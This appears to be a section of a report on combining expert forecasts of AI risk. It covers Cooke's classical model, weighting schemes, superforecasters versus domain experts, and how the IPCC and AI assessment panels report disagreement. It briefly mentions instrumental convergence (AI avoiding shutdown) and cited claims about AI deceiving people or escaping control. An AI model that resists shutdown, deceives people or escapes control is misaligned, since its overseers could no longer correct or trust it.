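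For AI researchers, the evidence mostly shows how groups' forecasts differ, not which group is right. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the original paper on the 2016 ESPAI, found that seniority and citation counts did not predict when a respondent expected HLMI. Region mattered much more. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. A survey's result could depend more on its respondents' region than on their eminence. Employer seems to matter little, at least among the four professions on LEAP's panel, which gave similar forecasts.

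Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety arguments. Of all participants, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The arguments may convince people who learn about them, or people who are already worried may seek them out. Giving extra weight to experts who know these arguments will raise the pooled risk estimate in either case, but only the first explanation would justify the extra weight.

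### Cooke's classical model

An analyst can test the experts directly instead of relying on their CVs. Roger Cooke's classical model does this with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Analysts have used the model for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out the steps.

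For every seed question, each expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit these percentages. If N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell into interval k, and pₖ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

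T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With many independent questions, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives this probability. A score near zero means the expert's stated probabilities are unlikely to be right.

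An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also rewards precision. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and usually adds 10% at each end. If interval k covers a share rₖ of this range, the expert's information on that question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

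The information score, I, is the average over all the questions. It does not depend on whether the expert was right.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 100% and uses them in a linear pool.

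Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. On a typical question, with the range rescaled from 0 to 100, expert A's three numbers are 30, 50 and 70, and expert B's are 40, 50 and 60. B's intervals are half as wide, but four of the ten true values fall outside them, compared with two for A.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| T | 0.89 | 6.22 |
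| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 80% | 20% |

If A's forecast implies a 10% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2035 and B's implies 40%, the weighted pool gives 16%, while equal weights would give 25%. A cut-off above 0.10 would exclude B, and the result would be A's 10%.

Calibration usually determines the weights, because the best expert's calibration score in real panels is often at least ten thousand times the worst expert's, while information scores vary much less. In the studies since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05.

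### Tests on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the classical model beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the seed questions, which are the questions used to set its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticises an earlier comparison of this kind for reusing the seed questions and for judging the pools by the same product of calibration and information that the model's weights are chosen to maximise.

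A fair test of the weights needs questions that weren't used to set them, but analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen did this by leaving out one question at a time, and found that the classical model did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the test to 40.

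Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the model. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads half the time. The experts deserve equal weight, so their pool gives heads a 50% chance. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pool gives tails only a 32% chance when predicting the omitted toss. The objection is sound, but the example also shows a weakness in the weights, since a single toss changed them from equal to four to one.

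Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The classical model had the higher combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and the model did better in 42.

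The weighted pools owed these wins to narrower forecasts, which earned them higher information scores. In the test of 49 studies, their average calibration score on the new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They still won because, under the combined score, twice the information makes up for half the calibration. That may be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is less attractive to a government that mainly fears being surprised by a catastrophe.

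The results also varied widely between studies. The weighted pool's combined score was 7.5 times the equal-weight pool's in a study of flight-crew errors, but only 0.44 times in a study of surgical procedures. Weighting helped most when at least one panel member was very well calibrated.

Weighting experts improves a single best estimate only modestly. When Cooke and colleagues compared estimates with the true values, the average of the experts' medians had errors 1.46 times as large as those of the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median of the best weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling the experts' whole distributions rather than averaging their medians. Unequal weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

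Cooke and colleagues have strong evidence that some experts are better than others. They randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members, which would barely change the gap between the best and worst members if good and bad answers were just luck. In the real panels, that gap was larger than luck could plausibly explain. These differences can still be hard to measure with ten questions.

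### Why equal weights are hard to beat

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that choosing weights adds uncertainty that equal weights avoid. This uncertainty can be large. In the two-expert example, if two more of the true values had fallen just outside A's intervals, one at each end, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, and A's share of the weight from 80% to 32%.

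Even perfectly calibrated experts can get very different weights by luck. With enough seed questions, such an expert's calibration score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two of these experts are equally informative and their scores are independent, one gets more than twice the other's weight half of the time, and more than nine times the other's weight a ninth of the time. More seed questions make it easier to spot poorly calibrated experts, but they don't reduce this variation between perfectly calibrated ones.

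Giving more weight to the wrong expert also tends to increase the error by more than giving it to the right one reduces it. Suppose that two experts make independent errors, with an average squared error of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Equal weights give an average squared error of 0.75. The best weights, two-thirds and one-third, reduce it by 0.08 to 0.67, but reversing them raises it by 0.25 to 1. The analyst therefore has to pick the better expert more than 75% of the time for unequal weights to reduce the error on average. If the errors are normally distributed, an analyst who compares the experts on five test questions picks the better one 77% of the time, and ten questions raise this to 86%. A smaller difference between the experts would take more questions to detect.

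Seed questions whose answers share a cause make the problem worse. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the calibration score assumes independent questions. If several questions depend on the same trend and it turns out to be unusual, a calibrated expert can get many of them wrong at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seed questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

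Seed questions about AI benchmarks would have correlated answers, because a general advance in language models raises many scores at once. Such an advance would make everyone who had expected slower progress look badly calibrated. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. The classical model is therefore worth trying for AI forecasts a year or two ahead, with seed questions from several areas, but it isn't a sound basis for weighting forecasts of extinction.

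An analyst who has some evidence about the experts' accuracy but doesn't fully trust it can average the performance weights with equal weights. In the two-expert example, this would give A 65% of the weight instead of 80%.

### Track records, recent forecasts and subjective weights

Forecasting platforms have many resolved questions, so they can weight people by their track records without setting a special test. The selection of superforecasters was an extreme version of this. According to Colson and Cooke, it effectively gave 98% of the tournament's participants a weight of zero.

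Weights that follow Bayes' rule can become too extreme. If one forecaster's logarithmic score is better than another's by an average of 0.05 per question, then after 100 independent questions Bayes' rule would give the first forecaster e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the second. That would make sense if exactly one of them had the right probabilities. But if each knows things the other doesn't, the pool would lose nearly all of the second forecaster's knowledge because of a small difference in accuracy.

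Metaculus's community forecast gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site orders forecasters from oldest forecast to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest counts about 19 times as much as the 50th, and the newest quarter of the forecasts gets about 78% of the weight. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the accuracy of every pool in the earlier Metaculus comparison.

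Weighting forecasts by recency doesn't require the analyst to judge anyone's ability. It helps because older forecasts can't reflect what has happened since they were made, which is an advantage for AI timelines, where researchers have changed their minds quickly. It is less useful when there has been little relevant news, because it needlessly discards most of the panel's opinions. It can also exaggerate a passing mood if recent forecasters are all reacting to the same event.

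A third option is for the analyst to choose the weights by judgement. Staff at the research institute Epoch AI did this in their 2023 *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines*, rating published models and forecasts by how convincing they found them. Among models that estimate what it would take to build transformative AI, they preferred Ajeya Cotra's, which compares AI training with biological systems and had a median of 2052. Among models based on the general record of technological progress, they preferred Tom Davidson's, which had a median later than 2100. Their highest-rated judgement-based forecast, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, had a median of 2043.

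Subjective weights can reflect things that no score measures, such as a flawed assumption in a model. But raters who already expect transformative AI soon may find the models with early dates more convincing, so the weighted result would partly repeat their own forecast. Studies may also overlap, since forecasters often read the published models before giving a date. Anyone who uses subjective weights should publish them alongside the result for equal weights. For example, if a study that gives a 50% chance by 2050 gets three times the weight of one that gives 10%, the combined forecast is 40%, compared with 30% under equal weights.

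### Superforecasters or domain experts

An analyst who combines forecasts from superforecasters and domain experts is also choosing how much weight to give each group, and can do so without noticing. If a panel has 80 of each and everyone counts equally, each group gets half the weight. If the organisers then recruit another 160 experts, the experts' share rises to 75%, even though nobody has learned more about which group is more accurate.

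There is stronger evidence that superforecasters have general forecasting skill, and most have less of their career or income tied to AI. But their records come mainly from short-run questions. By Goldman's standard, such a record is good evidence of skill on similar questions but weak evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction.

Domain experts understand the technology better. XPT's experts were less surprised by recent AI advances than its superforecasters were, though perhaps only because they expected fast progress in general. Their knowledge is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't prove that they can accurately estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

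The table shows how much the weights matter when combining the two groups' final medians in XPT (3% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI) and in the adversarial collaboration (20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe). It treats each group's median as a single forecast.

| Weight on the more worried group | XPT, arithmetic mean | XPT, geometric mean of odds | Collaboration, arithmetic mean | Collaboration, geometric mean of odds |
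|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.64% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Moving all the weight from superforecasters to experts raises the XPT estimate about eightfold, while moving it all from the sceptics to the worried group raises the collaboration's estimate 167-fold.

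The evidence doesn't show which group deserves more weight, so it is better to report their forecasts separately. An average of 1.7% for XPT would hide the fact that the typical expert thought the risk higher and the typical superforecaster thought it much lower. A government given separate figures still has to make one decision, but it can do so without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose it would pay for a precaution whenever the risk is above 1%. The weighted arithmetic mean of XPT's medians exceeds 1% once the experts get about 24% of the weight, so the government only has to decide whether they deserve at least that much. With the geometric mean of odds, they would need about 47%.

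## How science-policy bodies report disagreement

Governments can also get expert opinion from an assessment report, in which a group of scientists reviews the research and agrees on a text. The group combines its members' views by discussion and drafting rather than with a formula, and readers see the group's wording instead of each member's forecast.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has the best-known rules for reporting disagreement. Two newer bodies assess AI, and neither uses the IPCC's scales.

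### Confidence and likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge their confidence in the finding, on a scale from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into confidence, but confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. Authors add a likelihood only if they can put a probability on the finding, which usually means their confidence is high.

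Confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. A physicist can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone forecasting a technology that nobody has built may also say 50%, but with very low confidence, because there is hardly any evidence for that figure. A pooled probability would make the two cases look the same. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the 2010 guidance was meant to distinguish the scales for confidence and probability more clearly and get the IPCC's working groups to use them consistently.

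| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges for the likelihood terms overlap, so "likely" can mean odds of two to one or nineteen to one. Jebeile and Drouet (2014) point out that the guidance also lets authors derive a likelihood from "statistical analysis of observations or model results, or expert judgment". One finding may rest on decades of measurements and another with the same label on a discussion among a few specialists, so readers need the confidence rating to tell them apart.

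An IPCC author team would probably rate forecasts of extinction from AI as having limited evidence and low agreement. The middle 90% of researchers' answers in the 2023 ESPAI ranged from 0% to 70%. The team would then report low confidence and give no likelihood. That would describe the state of knowledge fairly but would not help a government that needs to know whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

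### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Many answers fell outside the IPCC's ranges, even when the volunteers had the definitions in front of them. Budescu and other colleagues later ran a similar experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, lower for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". Their answers came closer to the official definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

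Some of this shift may arise because the probability scale is bounded. A reader unsure what "very unlikely" means can overestimate it by a lot but can't go below zero. The shift still affects decisions. If the authors mean 5% and a reader understands 25%, a precaution will look five times as valuable as the authors' estimate implies. Printing the number in the sentence is an easy remedy, but it only works when the authors have a number.

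### Two ways to report sea-level rise

Ice sheets are a good comparison for AI because the worst outcomes depend on processes that nobody has observed at full scale. GlobalMass, a research project on sea level, gives the example of marine ice cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight.

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level if the world warmed to 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The researchers weighted the specialists' answers with Cooke's classical model, then drew 50,000 random values from the pooled distributions to produce totals.

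In the 5 °C world, the median contribution of the ice sheets to sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.51 metres, and the 95th percentile was 1.78 metres. When Bamber and colleagues included glaciers and the expansion of warming water, the pooled forecast gave at least a 5% chance of a total rise above 2 metres.

That result depends partly on whether the three ice sheets would suffer extreme losses at the same time. If each had an independent 5% chance of an extreme loss, the chance of all three suffering one would be 1 in 8,000. If the same warming caused all three losses, the chance could be 1 in 20. Allowing for such links raised the researchers' estimates by about 15%.

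The table compares their result with the IPCC's for very high emissions or warming. The studies measure the rise from slightly different starting years, which changes the figures by only a few centimetres.

| Forecast for 2100 | Median | Middle two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, fifth assessment (2013) | 0.74 m | 0.52–0.98 m |
| Bamber and colleagues (2019) | 1.11 m | 0.79–1.74 m |
| IPCC, sixth assessment (2021), main range | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
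| IPCC, sixth assessment, with poorly understood ice processes | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

Bamber and colleagues note that 2 metres is more than twice the upper value in the fifth assessment. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because their figure is a 95th percentile and the IPCC's 0.98 metres is the top of a "likely" range, which can exclude up to a third of the probability. The top of their middle range, 1.74 metres, is still almost 1.8 times the IPCC's figure.

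In its sixth assessment, the IPCC kept a narrow main range for sea-level rise, with medium confidence, and reported the worst case separately. It wrote that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, and marked this as low confidence. The ice-sheet elicitation was part of the evidence for the worst case, which the summary's chart shows as a dashed line above the shaded range. Readers can therefore see the worst case without mistaking it for the central forecast, whereas trimming the extreme answers would have hidden it. But the IPCC did not say how probable the worst case was.

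### Does consensus hide the tails?

The separate treatment of the worst case followed years of criticism. In 2007, the IPCC published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for sea-level rise by the end of the century, which left out the full effects of faster ice flow. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the basic science was well established, so policymakers also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus might exclude or play down. Oppenheimer later helped run the ice-sheet elicitation.

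Drafting by consensus could hide disagreement. Suppose seven authors put a risk between 1% and 5% and three put it between 20% and 50%. A range that covers everyone's estimate would have to run from 1% to 50%. The authors may instead agree on the majority's figure, which leaves out the other three, or on a sentence such as "the risk is not negligible", which all ten can accept but which gives the reader very little information.

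The IPCC can argue that it hid nothing, since the 2007 report stated that larger rises could not be excluded and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound. If the IPCC had published a probability without support in the literature, it might have lost the authority that makes governments listen. The few scientists with the most alarming forecasts may also be wrong. This is a fair defence of the text, but a planner can't put a caveat into a calculation the way they can put in 0.59 metres.

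Mastrandrea and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in the 2010 guidance. They warned authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and encouraged them to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. Expert elicitation doesn't fully solve the problem either. When 22 people answer and a few receive most of the weight, one or two experts can determine the upper tail of the combined estimate.

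### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and led its writing team of more than 30 people. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an Expert Advisory Panel, which "provided technical feedback only". Companies, civil society groups and senior researchers also commented on drafts.

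The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the first edition, gives the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The Chair first tries to reach consensus with the advisory panel. If that fails, the Chair decides, and panel members may have their differing views noted in footnotes or an appendix. Only panel members have this formal right, so a writer who disagrees has to persuade the others or rely on the text to mention the dispute.

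Those procedures called for a review before later editions. The UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still allowed for dissenting views. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that they considered reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". Their summary of the process does not mention dissenting footnotes. They also state that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any other contributor or any government.

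Letting one person decide the final text avoids the weak sentences that come from needing everyone's approval. It also makes the result depend more on the choice of Chair, and Bengio is well known for warning about extinction. The procedures limit this influence by requiring the report to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress to 2030 could plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, with "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They explain that researchers can't reliably predict when particular capabilities will appear, that data, energy or money may run short, and that there is little evidence on how far AI will speed up its own development. They present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), all of which they describe as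 plausible, rather than a pooled probability.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for structured reasoning and computer work | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power under Moore's law |
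| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The IPCC also uses scenarios without giving their probabilities, but its scenarios describe future emissions, which governments can influence. For each scenario, it gives a likely range for the climate's response. Assigning probabilities to the emissions scenarios would partly mean forecasting what the IPCC's own readers will do. The OECD's scenarios also depend on choices, such as how much companies invest, but they depend too on how far present methods can go, a technical fact that no government controls. Experts can have useful opinions about that, and the four scenarios don't show how those opinions are distributed.

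The report includes some probabilities. For example, AI-forecasting specialists gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues then write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but they don't say which forecasters they mean. They presumably mean the superforecasters, because the specialists had already given 20%. If so, the two groups disagree mostly about whether AI will become that good at research, and much less about what would follow if it did.

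### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare it with the IPCC. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people applied, and the General Assembly appointed 40 members in February 2026. In March, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

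The two panels differ in how much control governments have over the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The United Nations states that the AI Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments wanted the UN to provide administrative support without influencing the content.

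The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous"). The report doesn't define how many of the 40 members make a broad consensus, rate its findings for confidence or likelihood, or record which members disagreed with what.

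Some of the wording is therefore compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. The Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the risk at 0.5% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree with that sentence.

The IPCC's procedure would have made some of the Panel's findings more informative. The Panel cites a study in which employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that AI's effects depend on institutions. That may be right, but the US result covers only young workers in certain occupations, so the two studies may also have measured different things. An IPCC team would probably have called the evidence limited and the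 agreement low, and readers would have known that the explanation was tentative.

The Panel does point out disagreement in places. It lists questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. It also reports that economic forecasts differ by an order of magnitude, but it is hard to tell how far apart they are because they don't all measure the same thing. In one forecast, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) over ten years. In another, it raises GDP by 5% to 7% over the same period. In a third, full automation raises output about tenfold.

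The Panel compares these estimates with a survey median of about 1.2% a year by 2030 for AI's contribution to productivity. In a footnote, however, it describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, which would include growth from all other sources. If AI alone added 1.2% a year for ten years, productivity would rise by about 13%, far above the lowest estimate. If 1.2% is the total, AI's share could be small, and the survey might not contradict that estimate.

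The Panel describes how AI may develop in the short, medium and long term, ending with self-improving systems and exponential acceleration. It mentions shortages of energy and data but does not describe a future in which progress stalls, although Bengio and colleagues had described one five months earlier. Readers can't tell whether the Panel had come to consider that future less plausible or had chosen a shorter format.

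When the two reports agree, readers shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the Panel and were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for claims about AI that deceives people or escapes their control.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements although its mandate is to document them. They want the Panel to explain what counts as consensus, present minority positions with their reasons, and state its confidence in calibrated language. Panel members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report and want the Panel to publish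 them. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

The Panel had about four months to write a report covering everything from farming to cyberattacks, and it called the report preliminary. Lack of time is a reasonable excuse for not holding a formal elicitation, but a weaker one for leaving out confidence ratings, which would have added only one or two words to each main finding. The Panel plans shorter briefs on particular topics and could try such ratings there first.

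Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting a separate advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds vote. Footnotes would preserve minority views with little downside. Voting on the wording is riskier because, in a body of 40, 27 members could remove a warning that the other 13 considered essential, and without a footnote nobody outside would know.

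### What a government can do with each form

A pooled distribution is the easiest form to use in a calculation. Suppose a coastal city is preparing for 5 °C of warming. A higher sea wall would cost 3 units and prevent a loss of 100 if the sea rises by more than 2 metres, so it is worth building if the chance of that rise is above 3%. The ice-sheet elicitation gives at least 5%, so the city should build. The IPCC's main range isn't enough to decide, because up to a third of the probability lies outside it and the IPCC doesn't specify how much of that is above 2 metres. The low-confidence warning gives the city a reason to consider the danger, but no way to work out how much to spend on avoiding it.

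The calculation is only as reliable as the pooled estimate. If the city thinks there is a 50% chance that the elicitation is sound, and assumes there is no risk if it isn't, an estimate of 5% falls to 2.5%, and the wall is no longer worth its cost.

Numerical forecasts are also useful because they can be proved wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave a 50% chance of AI scoring 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The UN Panel's report, published five months later, gives a best score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast was clearly too cautious, and readers can take this into account next time. Readers would learn less from a statement that progress might plateau or accelerate, which would be right either way.

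Scenarios help a government look for a policy that works tolerably well in very different futures. The table gives invented losses for three policies under the OECD's four scenarios.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Build oversight that can expand quickly | 5 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Impose strict limits now | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

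Two reasonable ways of reading the table lead to different choices. A government that wants the smallest worst-case loss should impose strict limits, which can lose no more than 30 units. A government that wants to minimize regret should compare each policy with the best one for each scenario. It should then choose expandable oversight, which never does more than 20 units worse than the best policy, compared with 30 for strict limits and 80 for changing nothing.

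Even rough probabilities can resolve this. If the first three scenarios are equally likely, expandable oversight has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of acceleration is between about 3% and 49%, so a government only needs to decide whether the chance is in that range.

Probabilities would also let the government learn from events. Suppose it first gives each scenario 25%, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if progress continues or accelerates as if it stalls or slows. It should then raise "continues" and "accelerates" to 33% each and lower "stalls" and "slows" to 17% each, a change that a list of four plausible futures without probabilities would not show.

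Reporting expert camps separately lets a government check whether their dispute affects its decision. The specialists' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% were for a burst of rapid progress, which is not quite the same event as the OECD's fourth scenario. But if a government used them as rough estimates for that scenario, both would fall between 3% and 49%, so both camps would recommend expandable oversight. An average of 14% would lead to the same policy but hide their agreement on it. If one camp had said 1% instead, the average could still fall within that range, and the government would not know that its choice depended on which camp it believed.
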